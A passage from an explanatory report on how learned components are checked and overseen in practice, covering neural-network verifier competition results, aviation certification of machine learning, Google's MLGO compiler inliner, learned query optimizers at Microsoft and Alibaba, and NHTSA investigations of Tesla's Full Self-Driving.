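| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
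| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 36 |
| Small vision transformers | about 70,000 | 200 | 123 |

Size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The winner settled every question about a network with 138 million parameters but only three fifths of the questions about transformers with 70,000. The number of cases to check depends on how many units can switch from one side of their bend to the other across the inputs being considered, and transformers also contain functions that are not made of straight lines. The winner settled 38 of 60 deliberately difficult questions about image classifiers. On the traffic-sign questions, all 36 of its answers were counterexamples, so it did not prove any picture safe from small changes.

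The second row covers some of the database components from the previous section. The properties to be proved include that the networks keep their errors within set limits and that a larger input always gives a larger output, the monotonicity rule that several learned row estimators broke. α,β-CROWN proved every property in the row, whereas the researchers who trained MSCN to be monotonic could only count violations on test queries. But the proofs cover only particular ranges of input, and the networks differ slightly from those a database would run. A real learned index often uses one small model to choose the next. Verifiers handle that switch badly, so the benchmark's designers trained one larger network instead.

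Verifiers can be wrong too. One unfinished tool gave 955 wrong or unsupported answers in the main part of the competition, a more established one gave 94, and the winner gave one. Vibecheck, which came second, gave none, although its developers used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, to write it over two months. When two tools disagree, the organisers ask for the counterexample and run it. But if a tool wrongly reports a proof and nobody finds a counterexample, it still gets the points. A verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer questions, while no other tool reported more than 123. ACT had given ten wrong answers elsewhere, and the transformer benchmark's designers had warned that the benchmark might not expose faulty verifiers. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

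### What aviation regulators ask for

Aircraft software has to meet standards written for ordinary code. Engineers must trace each line to a written requirement and then measure how much of the code their tests run. If no test reaches a branch, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the branch is unnecessary. The standards are stricter when a failure could do more harm, from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down through B, C and D.

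Neither check works for a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain that no one can trace a requirement to a weight, because a single weight has no human-readable meaning. Coverage can be measured, but it is useless because almost any input exercises every neuron to some degree, so one test can reach 100%. The three engineers, from Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, describe two attempts to find other evidence, rather than suggesting that the old standards simply make an exception.

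The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began with general guidance that asks companies to document where the training data came from, whether it covers the conditions in which the system will operate, and how each version of the model was made. Companies must also show that the model performs well on separate data and that moving it to the aircraft's computer doesn't change its behaviour. This restores some traceability, though it links a model to its data and training instead of linking each line of code to a requirement. EASA has said it will at first accept only models that finish learning before they enter service, and none at levels A or B.

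The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began with individual applications. Collins Aerospace proposed a small network that recommends a cruising altitude, to replace an algorithm that needed much more computation. The function is at level D because a pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation. The company and the FAA agreed on what evidence would show that the network met existing rules, including descriptions of its data, training, operating conditions and test results. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA also warns against treating AI as a person and holds the people who design and develop the system accountable.

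SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the industry, have not yet finished a shared standard. They formed a joint committee in 2019, and in 2021 it published a statement of concerns about the gaps in existing standards. In 2025 EUROCAE held an open consultation on a draft of the new standard, ED-324/ARP6983. In slides from August 2025, the committee gave June 2026 as its target for publication. EUROCAE still lists the standard as a draft, and the committee's next meeting is on 7 December 2026.

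The first version of the standard will cover only levels C and D, because the committee couldn't agree on guidance for A and B. Software whose failure could lead to a mid-air collision would probably need level A or B, so the standard would not yet apply to networks like those for ACAS Xu. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA also worries that the draft puts too much weight on how engineers develop a model and too little on testing the finished one. EASA is studying formal proofs as possible evidence, along with runtime monitors, which watch a component as it operates. But a proof alone would not be enough for certification. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US transport department's repository, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

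## Company reports on learned compilers and query optimizers

No regulator certifies ordinary compilers or query optimizers, so the companies that run them decide how much evidence a learned component needs. Google has put neural networks into a compiler, and Microsoft and Alibaba have added learned components to query optimizers that handle very large workloads. Their engineers have published accounts of how they did it and what they gained.

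### The old inlining rule

A compiler translates source code into machine instructions and optimizes them for size or speed. Inlining, which replaces a function call with a copy of the function's body, can improve both. Inlining a short function that is called from only one place shrinks the program by removing both the call and the separate function, but inlining a long function everywhere it is called might add thirty copies. Each decision also changes the code that later decisions depend on, and no known algorithm quickly finds the best combination for large programs.

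*MLGO* (Trofin, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes LLVM's hand-written rule for deciding whether to inline a function call. The compiler estimates the cost of the called function's body after inlining, leaving out instructions that would become unnecessary. It then compares that cost with a threshold, which depends on factors such as how often the call runs and whether the programmer marked the function "inline". For example, if a function has 60 instructions, each adding 1 to the cost, and a call passes it a constant that makes 40 of them unnecessary, the cost is 20. With a threshold of 25, the compiler inlines that call. Another call to the same function without the constant has a cost of 60 and is not inlined. An engineer can explain the difference by comparing each cost with the threshold.

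The full rule is much longer. *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 2,115 lines, excluding comments and blank lines. In that Google project, an AI system writes such heuristics as ordinary code. Some of the limits in hand-written inliners also have no basis except testing. Slides published by LLVM (2025) describe a newer inliner that copies a function with two callers only if the function has at most about 15 instructions, a threshold the slides call "arbitrary".

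### Training a network to decide

Google's engineers used a framework they called MLGO to replace a compiler's hand-written inlining heuristic with a small neural network. They began with inlining to reduce program size, because size is easy to measure and doesn't vary between runs.

The network receives 11 numbers for each call. Three describe the calling function: how many basic blocks (stretches of instructions without a branch) it has, how many of those run only under some condition, and how many places use the function. Three more give the same information about the called function. The others are the call's position in the chain of calls, an estimate of the inlining cost, the number of constant arguments, and the total numbers of functions and calls in the module (the unit of code being compiled). The old rule used roughly the same information. Engineers can still read every input,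 but they can't see how the network combines them.

Nobody knows the right answer for a given call, so there were no labelled examples to learn from. The engineers used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. They first trained the network to imitate the old rule, then had it compile many modules with some randomness in its decisions. Leaving out some refinements, the update after one module is:

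change in θ = α (R − B) Σ ∇ log π(a | s)

θ is the network's parameters and α is the step size. R is the number of bytes inlining saved with the network, and B is the number it saved with the old rule. π(a | s) is the probability the network gives decision a when its inputs are s, and moving the parameters in the direction ∇ log π makes that decision more likely. The sum covers every decision in the module.

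Suppose a module contains 200 calls, and inlining saves 3,000 bytes with the old rule and 3,400 with the network. R − B is 400, so the update makes all 200 decisions more likely, including any that made the program larger. Over thousands of compilations, the updates reinforce good decisions more often than bad ones. But the training record won't show an engineer why the network inlines a particular call, because training scored only whole modules.

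### What a bad answer can do

The compiler first handles the programmer's explicit instructions and rules out calls it can't legally inline. It then calculates the 11 numbers and runs the network, which returns yes or no. Existing code carries out the inlining. A bad answer from the network can therefore make the compiled program larger or slower, but never incorrect. Chen and colleagues point out that the same is true of any decision policy used in the network's place.

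Bad answers could also make the code grow so much that later stages of compilation became very slow, the kind of fault Shyamsunder warned about. Trofin and colleagues added a fixed limit on how much a module's instruction count may grow.

This protection works only if the surrounding code is correct for every choice the network might make, including those the old rule rarely made. Doerfert, Hosek and colleagues report in *Machine Learning Guided Optimizations (MLGO) in LLVM*, the slides for a panel of engineers, that training another MLGO model on the Chromium browser's code exposed several new compiler and linker bugs. It is unclear from the slides whether any of these bugs produced wrong programs.

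### Gains and users

On a Google search application with more than 28,000 modules, the network made the code 4.95% smaller than the old rule did. A deeper network, trained by a slower method, made it 5.94% smaller. Four months later, after both the compiler and the test programs had changed, the gains on other programs were somewhat smaller. In *MLGO*, a post on Google's research blog, Qian and Trofin (2022) reported a 6.3% size reduction for C++ code in Fuchsia, Google's operating system for small devices.

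These networks seem to lose effectiveness slowly. When Chen and colleagues ran their tests, the network Google was using was about two years old and still reduced the size of more than ten production programs by an average of 8.52%.

The second MLGO model helps with register allocation. A processor has a small number of registers, which hold the values it is working on. When they are all full, the compiler has to move a value to memory and load it again later, which takes time. The network chooses which value to move. In *MLGO Regalloc*, Brevdo, Li and colleagues (2021) reported that selected datacentre applications could answer 0.3% to 1.5% more queries per second.

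According to Trofin's lecture *ML Guided Optimizations ('MLGO')*, Fuchsia began using the inlining network around 2020, and Chrome on Android began using it in mid-2022. Google also applied the register-allocation model to services such as Search in 2022. LLVM's documentation page *Machine Learning - Guided Optimization (MLGO)* lists learned versions of only these two heuristics.

The inlining network was less suitable for fast phones. Chromium's *experiment: disable ML inliner on high-end builds*, a code change by an engineer at Arm, switched it off and gained about 2% on Speedometer 2.0, a test of browser speed. The engineer explained that Google had trained the network to reduce size, not to increase speed. He could detect the slowdown by compiling the browser without the network and measuring the difference, so he didn't need to understand any individual inlining decision.

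### Debugging a compiler that contains a network

Trofin and colleagues deliberately gave up on making the network's policy readable because they expected the network to make better decisions by using more inputs, and more combinations of inputs, than engineers can maintain in a hand-written rule.

They did propose a way to handle regressions. An engineer first adds the program that regressed to the training data and retrains. If that fails, the engineer studies the network's decisions, guesses what information it lacks, and adds that as an input. As a last resort, a machine-learning specialist changes the training method.

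The engineer has faster options when a fault blocks a release. The programmer can write an instruction in the source code that forces or forbids inlining, or the engineer can return to an earlier network or the hand-written rule for the affected module. The engineer could also train a special network for that module in about a day. With the network, engineers lose only the ability to adjust the thresholds.

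Much of this was still a plan. Trofin and colleagues acknowledged that they had less experience fixing regressions than creating a policy. The panel slides, written after Google had put both models to use, call maintainability the "make or break" issue. They still list as research questions how to fix a regression and how to tell when a model needs retraining. Someone who asked on the *llvm mlgo* mailing list how to use the register model was referred to Google's trained versions, with the warning "Mileage may vary for retraining".

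Reproducible builds, in which the same source code always produces the same program, were easier to keep. *A practical mechanism for applying Machine Learning for optimization policies in LLVM* (Trofin, 2020), the original proposal to LLVM's developers, explained that the network doesn't change while the compiler is in use. Google also gives its trained models version numbers, which distinguish a new model from a change in the compiler. Anyone can turn the network on or off with a compiler setting and compare the results, as Google's *Reduce Flutter engine size with MLGO* shows for Flutter, a toolkit for building apps.

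Reviewing an update is harder because comparing two sets of weights line by line isn't useful. LLVM's developers therefore store the weights as a binary file, and a reviewer has to compare the programs that the two versions produce. Outsiders also can't repeat the training of Google's models because it used internal code, but Trofin and colleagues published a demonstration that reached similar results with public code.

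Engineers can no longer explain why the compiler did not inline a call by citing a cost and a threshold. They can show the network's 11 inputs and its output, or change an input and run the network again. In practice, a programmer who cares about one call can override the network's decision, so the missing explanation matters more to the engineers improving the policy.

### Models that rewrite code

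A model that writes optimized code is a deciding component, because a mistake in its output is a mistake in the program. The panel slides describe one such model from Intel, the Neural Instruction Combiner. LLVM has thousands of hand-written patterns for replacing a few instructions with more efficient ones, whereas Intel's network reads a block of instructions and generates the replacement directly. The tool Alive2 then checks whether the old and new instructions do the same thing.

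Suppose a model replaces (x × 2) ÷ 2 with x. These can differ for 8-bit unsigned numbers, which range from 0 to 255 and wrap around when a result is larger. If x is 200, doubling it gives 400 − 256 = 144, and halving that gives 72. The checker turns both versions into logical formulas, and a solver searches for a value of x that makes them differ. It finds one, such as 200, so the compiler keeps the original code. A replacement is safe if no such value exists, regardless of how the model arrived at it.

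This check examines each output and doesn't require anyone to understand the model, much like the search that makes a learned index reliable. But Alive2 follows loops for only a limited number of iterations, so it can miss a difference that appears later.

Language models can also generate optimized code. In *Can Large Language Models Recover Semantic Optimization Opportunities That Compilers Miss?* (2026), the model only supplies a fact about the program that the compiler could not use before, and the compiler still does the optimizing. The fact also needs checking, because a compiler that relies on a false fact can produce a wrong program. *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* (2026) also combines a language model's guidance with formal control.

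### Steering a query optimizer

Most learned query optimizers in production are closer to MLGO's inliner than to a model that rewrites code. They build on Bao, which Marcus, Negi and colleagues (2021) developed at MIT and Intel. Bao steers the existing optimizer with hints, such as an instruction not to use loop joins.

No single hint suits every query. Turning off loop joins in PostgreSQL made one benchmark query three times as fast and another almost 50 times slower. Bao therefore has PostgreSQL's optimizer plan each query under 48 different sets of hints. A neural network predicts how long each plan will take, and the database runs the plan that Bao selects. Bao records the actual time, and after every 100 queries it retrains the network on up to 2,000 recent results.

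Retraining includes some randomness so that Bao sometimes tries plans whose speed it can't yet predict well. This helps it learn, but a user may have to wait while a bad plan runs. Marcus and colleagues note that operators who can't accept any slower queries can have Bao explore offline.

If a query is slow because of Bao's hints, an administrator can turn Bao off for that query alone. In one test on film data, Bao reduced the 99th-percentile query time from 130 seconds to under 20. It improved the median by less than 5%, so most of the time saved was on a few very slow queries.

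### One rule at a time at Microsoft

Microsoft adapted this idea for SCOPE, a system that runs hundreds of thousands of data-processing jobs a day. *Deploying a Steered Query Optimizer in Production at Microsoft* (Zhang, Interlandi and colleagues, 2022) describes the result, QO-Advisor. SCOPE's optimizer has 256 rules for transforming plans, which give far too many combinations to try as Bao does.

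In an earlier version, Microsoft's researchers tried 1,000 random combinations of rules for each job and test-ran the ten most promising. Some jobs took up to 90% less time, but the chosen combination could differ from the default in many rules. Zhang and colleagues wrote that if a job later became slower and someone reported it, "debugging is almost impossible".

QO-Advisor changes at most one rule per job. On average, about ten rules can affect a job's plan, so the model chooses among 11 options, including no change, instead of 1,024 combinations. If the job slows down, engineers know which rule to restore. The optimizer's developers can also see which of their rules make a difference and investigate them. As with Bao's hints, engineers can test the change but can't see why the model chose it.

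A program outside the optimizer prepares these changes once a day for jobs that run regularly, which make up more than 60% of SCOPE's jobs.

1. The program finds the rules that can affect each job's plan.
2. A model recommends changing one rule or none, based on which changes have lowered the optimizer's cost estimates before.
3. The optimizer compiles the job with the change. If the estimated cost doesn't fall, the program drops the change.
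4. For each group of jobs that share a template, one job runs in a test environment, with and without the change.
5. A second model predicts the change in processing time from how much data the test run read and wrote. The recommendation passes only if the predicted saving is at least 10%.
6. The program writes the approved changes to a file, and the optimizer applies them when those jobs next arrive.

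The test runs are necessary because the optimizer's estimates are poor. Zhang and colleagues found no real correlation between estimates and running times for 950 jobs. More than 40% of the jobs with large improvements in estimated cost became slower.

Actual running times can mislead engineers too. The team ran a set of jobs ten times each without changing anything. The running time varied by over 5% for more than 90% of the jobs, and by over 100% for a few. An engineer who sees a job take twice as long can't tell from one run whether the new rule is responsible. Total processing time varied less, so the team aimed to reduce that instead. Among jobs with a predicted saving of at least 10%, 85% achieved it.

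Zhang and colleagues report results from testing QO-Advisor on 70 jobs from a single day, before its release. Total processing time fell by 14.3% and total running time by 8.9%. The worst-affected job needed 15% more processing time, compared with 100% more in the earlier version. About one job in five took longer to finish, and the worst took about 45% longer. Microsoft turned QO-Advisor on by default for this workload in November 2021. The paper doesn't report how many users complained afterwards or how often engineers had to reverse a change.

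The team expected only about 5% of distinct jobs to match a recommendation, so the old optimizer still planned most jobs without help. They were cautious because SCOPE is so large that a slowdown in even 1% of its jobs, they wrote, could overwhelm the product team with incident reports.

### Four obstacles at Alibaba

Alibaba's data warehouse, MaxCompute, handles more than 40 million queries a day for over 100,000 projects, each with its own tables and users. Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Query Optimizer in Alibaba MaxCompute*, name four obstacles to using a learned optimizer there:

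- The cost of a query depends on how busy the machines are. The same query's cost can fluctuate by up to 50%.
- Statistics about the data are often missing or out of date, because the tables are huge and change constantly.
- Running extra plans just to train a model would be too expensive, and trying them on users' queries would be too risky.
- A model that helps one project may do nothing for another, or slow it down.

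MaxCompute's LOAM system also steers the existing optimizer. Experts let LOAM change only six of MaxCompute's 75 adjustable settings, choosing ones that seemed unlikely to produce terrible plans. LOAM also scales the optimizer's row estimates up or down to get different plans. A neural network then predicts how much processing each plan will need, and MaxCompute runs the plan with the lowest predicted amount. The existing optimizer's own plan is always one of the candidates.

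LOAM deals with the first obstacle by learning from records that include how busy the machines were. The load during a new query can't be known in advance, so LOAM assumes average conditions. Suppose plan A costs 100 on idle machines and 160 on busy ones, while plan B always costs 120. If both conditions are equally likely, A costs 130 on average, so B is the better choice, even though it costs 20 more than A on idle machines. A reviewer who later finds a lower-cost plan for a query therefore hasn't necessarily found a mistake by the model. In Alibaba's tests, even the best possible choices made without knowing the conditions cost about 10% more than choices made with that knowledge.

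LOAM trains only on past queries, so it doesn't have to run extra plans. But those records contain plans that the old optimizer chose, and LOAM has to predict the costs of other plans. The same mismatch caused trouble for the models Heinrich and colleagues tested. To address it, LOAM trains one network to predict costs and a second to tell, from the first network's internal values, whether a plan came from the old optimizer or from LOAM's changes. The first network is also trained to make the two kinds of plan hard to tell apart, so its predictions carry over better to the new plans.

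Alibaba plans to use LOAM only on selected projects. Three fixed rules exclude the 59.5% of projects that have too few past queries or tables that don't last long. A second learned model ranks the rest by its estimate of how much their current query plans could improve. Experts decide how many of the top-ranked projects get LOAM, and engineers test each project's model on past queries before using it.

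Weng and colleagues sampled 30 of the projects that passed the three rules and tested LOAM on the five with the most room for improvement. The table shows the average amount of processing each query required.

| Project | Existing optimizer | LOAM | LOAM without the second network in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,438 | 7,537 | 9,136 |
| 2 | 2,107,260 | 1,621,243 | 1,807,823 |
| 3 | 3,065 | 3,029 | 3,016 |
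| 4 | 1,162 | 1,162 | 1,174 |
| 5 | 99,284 | 68,617 | 92,488 |

LOAM cut costs by 10% to about 30% on three projects and hardly changed them on the other two. Even on the successful projects, some queries became slower. On project 1, it clearly improved 50 of 184 queries and slowed down 26. On project 2, it improved 70 of 101 and slowed down 8. On projects 3 and 4, slower queries were at least as common as faster ones.

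From these results, Weng and colleagues estimate that at least 4% of all MaxCompute projects would save 10% or more. They multiplied the 40.5% of projects that passed the three rules by the success rate of three in 30. But three successes in a random sample of 30 are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 27%, so the share of all projects could be from 1% to 11%. The team ran queries from Alibaba's real workloads in a test environment and does not report results from live use.

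The four obstacles don't include debugging. An engineer can see which settings produced a plan, but Weng and colleagues describe no way to find out why the network selected it. They rely on choosing projects carefully and testing in advance.

### What the old optimizer is still for

Stockfish's developers deleted their hand-written evaluation once it added very little playing strength, but the companies kept their old optimizers because the learned components can't work without them. At Microsoft and Alibaba, the old optimizer produces every plan, including those the learned model selects. In LLVM, the hand-written inlining rule is still the default. Training started by imitating that rule and also used it as the baseline for measuring improvement. Engineers therefore still have a working alternative to compare with the learned component when they suspect a fault.

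*Learned Offline Query Planning via Bayesian Optimization* (Tao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that most real deployments, including some at Meta, Microsoft and Alibaba, search for better plans offline rather than while handling users' queries, and save the plans that beat the old optimizer's. When a query arrives, the database uses the saved plan if there is one and the old optimizer if there isn't. This works because many queries repeat. On the median database in Amazon's Redshift service, 60% of queries were exact repeats.

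During offline search, a terrible plan wastes some machine time, but no user waits for it. The search produces a list of saved plans or rule changes, which changes what an auditor has to check. Engineers can read the list, test its entries and delete any that cause trouble without knowing how the model found them. LOAM and MLGO don't offer such a list, because their networks, though trained beforehand, still run on each new query or call.

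A saved plan that was faster when the system tested it can become outdated as the data changes. Tao and colleagues' research system, BayesQO, therefore monitors how saved plans perform and decides when to search again. *Query Optimization in the Wild* gives changing workloads and the cost of training and running models as reasons companies hesitate to use learned optimizers at all.

Company reports can include facts that laboratory benchmarks would probably miss, such as how much an unchanged job's running time varies across Microsoft's machines. But companies can leave failures out of their reports. The slowdown on fast phones became public because Chromium's developers publish their code changes. If a Microsoft or Alibaba engineer found a similar problem in SCOPE or MaxCompute, the problem could remain in an internal ticket.

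Learned steering can also make the hand-written optimizer easier to debug. Whenever a hint produces a faster plan, engineers have an example of a mistake by the old optimizer. *QO-Insight* (Anneser, Petruccelli and colleagues, 2023), a project with engineers from Meta, presents a tool that shows the two plans side by side and highlights the differences. In a demonstration, an expert finds two recurring faults in PostgreSQL's optimizer, both in hand-written code that a developer can edit. The optimizer often builds a join's lookup table from the larger of two tables, although its own estimates show which is larger. It also uses indexes too often because it underestimates how many rows will match.

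## Recall and investigation files on driving software

Microsoft and Alibaba choose what to publish about their query optimizers. Carmakers in the United States have less choice because the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), can demand logs, video and internal analyses when it suspects a defect. Tesla replaced hand-written driving code with a neural network in 2024, and NHTSA investigated its cars before and after the change.

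Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. The software is a deciding component because a wrong output moves the car unless the driver reacts in time. NHTSA starts an investigation with a Preliminary Evaluation and may upgrade it to an Engineering Analysis, which Electrek (2026) describes as the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. Tesla can often repair recalled driving software over the air, without a visit to a garage.

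### The rolling-stop rule

In October 2020 Tesla gave some FSD drivers a function called "rolling stop", which let a car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph without stopping. In January 2022 it recalled the 53,822 cars with the software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filled in, lists seven conditions that all had to be true before a car would roll through:

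1. The driver had turned the function on in the FSD Beta settings.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
3. The car was "traveling below 5.6mph".
4. "No relevant moving cars are detected near the intersection".
5. "No relevant pedestrians or bicyclists are detected near the intersection".
6. The car had "sufficient visibility" on its approach.
7. No road into the intersection had a speed limit above 30 mph.

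If any condition was false, the car came to a complete stop. Someone who has never seen Tesla's code can use this list to predict what a car would do. At an empty four-way stop where every road had a 25 mph limit, a car with the function on would roll through at 5 mph. If one of the roads had a 35 mph limit, the car would stop. Some predictions remain uncertain, because Tesla did not define "relevant" or "sufficient", and a car that failed to detect a cyclist would treat condition 5 as true.

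Tesla met NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022 to discuss the "rolling stop" function and decided on 20 January to disable it. The update, firmware 2021.44.30.15, was due to start reaching cars in early February, and owners only had to install it. Tesla's support page, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality*, describes the recall as proactive, although the decision came a day after the second meeting. Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries, and Insurance Journal (2022) quotes Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, as writing that "there were no safety issues". Nobody had to investigate why the cars rolled through stop signs, only to decide whether they should.

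But by then the rule had been in use on public roads for fifteen months. Tesla's engineers could read it all along, but people outside the company couldn't until Tesla wrote it out for the recall.

### Teaching a network to stop

In August 2023 Musk, accompanied by Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, livestreamed a drive in a car running version 12 of FSD. Musk said that version 11 had over 300,000 lines of C++ code and that version 12 had "basically none of that" (Kothari, 2023, *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive*). Version 12 had no line of code for stopping at a stop sign or slowing down for a speed bump. The network had learned to drive from videos of people driving.

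Tesla began giving version 12 to ordinary customers in late January 2024. According to 42how's *End-to-End*, Tesla said in the release notes that a neural network replaced the written code for driving on city streets. Chen's *Tesla's New FSD Beta Is a Make-or-Break Bet on AI* quotes Tesla's description of it as "a single end-to-end neural network trained on millions of video clips", meaning that one network handles the whole path from camera images to driving commands. Both accounts of how much code Tesla removed come from Tesla itself. NHTSA later asked how FSD resolves conflicts between its maps and what its cameras perceive, so the agency did not assume that the network was the whole system.

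The rolling stop reappeared during Musk's drive, when the car slowed at one stop sign but drove over the painted line without halting. Elluswamy explained that, according to Tesla's data, only 0.5% of people stop completely at stop signs. Musk said that Tesla had specially trained the network to obey stop signs because regulators insisted.

A simplified calculation shows why ordinary examples would not teach a network to stop. Suppose a network is trained to predict the lowest speed a driver reaches at a stop sign by minimizing squared error. The best prediction is the average of the examples. If 199 drivers in 200 slow down to 4 mph and one stops, the average is 3.98 mph. Even if engineers repeat the complete stops until they make up half the examples, the average is 2 mph. The car will stop only if nearly all the examples show complete stops. Tesla's network predicts much more than one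 speed, but it also learns from what most of its examples show.

Engineers therefore have to select the rare clips of complete stops, or create new ones, and train on those. During the drive, Musk stressed that large amounts of mediocre data don't improve driving. But if drivers who stop completely also brake earlier than others, the network may learn to brake early as a side effect of the selection.

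In 2022 Tesla could disable the rolling-stop function without changing the rest of the program. In version 12, the tendency to roll through stop signs comes from the network's weights rather than from a line of code or a setting. Those weights may also affect how the car slows down for a pedestrian or a sharp bend, so changing them by hand could alter that behavior too. Tesla can instead retrain the network or, as makers of some other driving systems do, add a fixed rule that overrides it.

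### Red lights and wrong lanes

On 7 October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation of traffic violations by cars using Full Self Driving (FSD). It covers all cars that have ever had the system, an estimated 2,882,566. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) reports 58 incidents, 14 of which involved a crash or fire. The incidents caused 23 injuries and no deaths.

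Many of the reports concerned red lights. Eighteen complaints and one media report alleged that a car did not stop fully at a red light, did not stay stopped, or showed the driver the wrong light color. In six more cases, the car entered the intersection on red and crashed, and at least some of these cars had first stopped completely. Tesla had reported the six crashes under a standing order that requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving to NHTSA. Other reports described cars that turned into oncoming lanes or went straight from a turn-only lane.

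Several of the red-light incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to NHTSA that the fault might be repeatable. The agency understood that Tesla had "since taken action to address the issue at this intersection", but did not describe the action. Tesla might have corrected its map, added training examples from Joppa or written an exception for that location, and each would imply something different about other intersections.

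The rolling-stop report listed the exact conditions under which a car would break the rule. For the red lights, NHTSA had places, dates and outcomes, but had to ask Tesla for the causes. However, Tesla's engineers intended the rolling stop, whereas nobody meant the cars to run red lights, and an accidental fault in written code doesn't come with a list of conditions either.

Responsibility is also harder to assign fairly. Tesla classifies FSD as partial automation, so the driver is responsible for every maneuver, including those they did not choose and could not foresee. Some drivers complained that FSD gave no warning before it moved, so NHTSA made how much time drivers have to react one of its main questions.

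### What NHTSA asked for

NHTSA had 62 complaints by 3 December 2025, when it sent Tesla the eleven numbered requests in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). The agency asked for every related complaint, crash report and lawsuit, with the versions of the car's software, FSD and the map at the time. For each crash, it asked for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline had to include how FSD classified the traffic signal, whether the classification was correct, what movement FSD planned, what information it gave the driver and what the driver did.

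Tesla also had to list every relevant change to the system, the reason for it, and how much it had reduced the violations or was expected to reduce them. If Tesla did not plan a recall for a change, it had to explain why. The fine for an incomplete or late answer is up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of $139,356,994 for a related series of violations.

Tesla asked for more time on four occasions, and its reasons show what it could supply.

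| Request | What Tesla told NHTSA | Date of NHTSA's memo (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Find all related reports | Staff still had to read 8,313 records, at about 300 a day | 15 January |
| Give details of each incident | Staff could process about ten incidents a week | 15 January |
| Supply logs, crash-recorder data and video | Staff had to convert the files into a readable format | 20 February |
| Describe tests and changes to the system | Staff needed six more weeks, and would cover only FSD (Supervised), the current product | 4 March |
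| Provide crash timelines | Tesla would send data where it had them and written accounts where it didn't | 20 March |

According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), Tesla explained that searching for words likely to describe a traffic violation returned mostly unrelated records. The company could not query its database directly for every red light that a car had run. By NHTSA's next memo, Tesla had nearly finished its list of incidents and could start looking for the recordings. NHTSA then agreed to narrow the questions about tests and changes, and the March timetable it accepted set 17 April as the deadline for the last answers. No upgrade, closure or recall seems to have followed by early December 2026.

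### What a log can explain

Investigators can use the recordings to settle some questions about a learned system quickly. In July 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, reported on a Tesla that had crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. According to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, the board found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode the automation. Campbell (2026) notes in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* that NHTSA was also investigating the crash. Investigators did not need to understand the network to establish who had made the car accelerate.

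A log is less helpful when the network itself made the decision. Suppose a timeline of the kind NHTSA requested contains these entries:

- 14 seconds before the violation, FSD classifies the signal as red, correctly.
- 10 seconds before, the car stops.
- 1 second before, FSD's planned path extends across the intersection. The driver gets no warning.
- The car moves off while the signal is still red.

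An engineer can rule out a misread signal and an error by the driver. In hand-written code, they would next look for the condition that allowed the car to go. With a network, they could edit the video, for instance to remove a green arrow for the next lane, and run the network on it again. If the planned path now ends at the stop line, the arrow probably contributed. Sixt and colleagues studied Google's caching network in the same way and learned what influenced it without finding a rule for its decisions. Tesla can run such experiments, but an outsider with only the log can't.

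Such logs would be just as useful for hand-written code. Without them, an investigator can read every line of a program and still not know what the cameras detected before a crash. Cars that record more may be easier to investigate than older ones, even if their software is harder to read.

### Questions about training data

NHTSA asked questions more specific to machine learning in another investigation, which concerns sun glare, fog and dust. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021, so FSD relies on cameras, and separate software is supposed to detect when their view is too poor and warn the driver. The case is based on nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA upgraded it to an Engineering Analysis in March 2026, and *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) puts the number of cars covered at 3,203,754.

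NHTSA describes Tesla's response to the fatal November 2023 crash in the summary that closed the earlier stage. Tesla reported the crash on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection software the next day. It later analyzed the nine crashes and concluded that the update might have affected three of them if the cars had had it. Tesla could thus estimate what a change would have done in a particular crash, but it did not credit the update with any effect in the other six.

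On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, asking for the evidence behind such updates. It requested the size of the training, validation and test data, the number of examples showing fog, glare or dust, and ten randomly chosen training examples of each condition that triggers the software. It also asked Tesla to define "regressions", a term that appears often in the company's internal documents, and to state the expected and actual reduction in crashes from each update.

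Another request covered the software's cutoff and its counts of correct and incorrect detections. Suppose a network scores how badly each scene affects the cameras, and the car warns the driver when the score is above a cutoff. Engineers test it on 1,000 scenes with glare and 9,000 clear ones (the numbers are invented).

| Cutoff | Glare detected | Glare missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 600 | 400 | 90 |
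| 0.5 | 850 | 150 | 900 |

People chose the cutoff, so a regulator can ask them to justify 0.8 just as it could ask about 5.6 mph. The table doesn't show why the network missed glare in any particular scene. Someone has to look through the missed scenes to find anything they have in common, such as a low sun behind a truck. This is one reason to ask for examples.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company more time for some of them.

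### How NHTSA judges a repair

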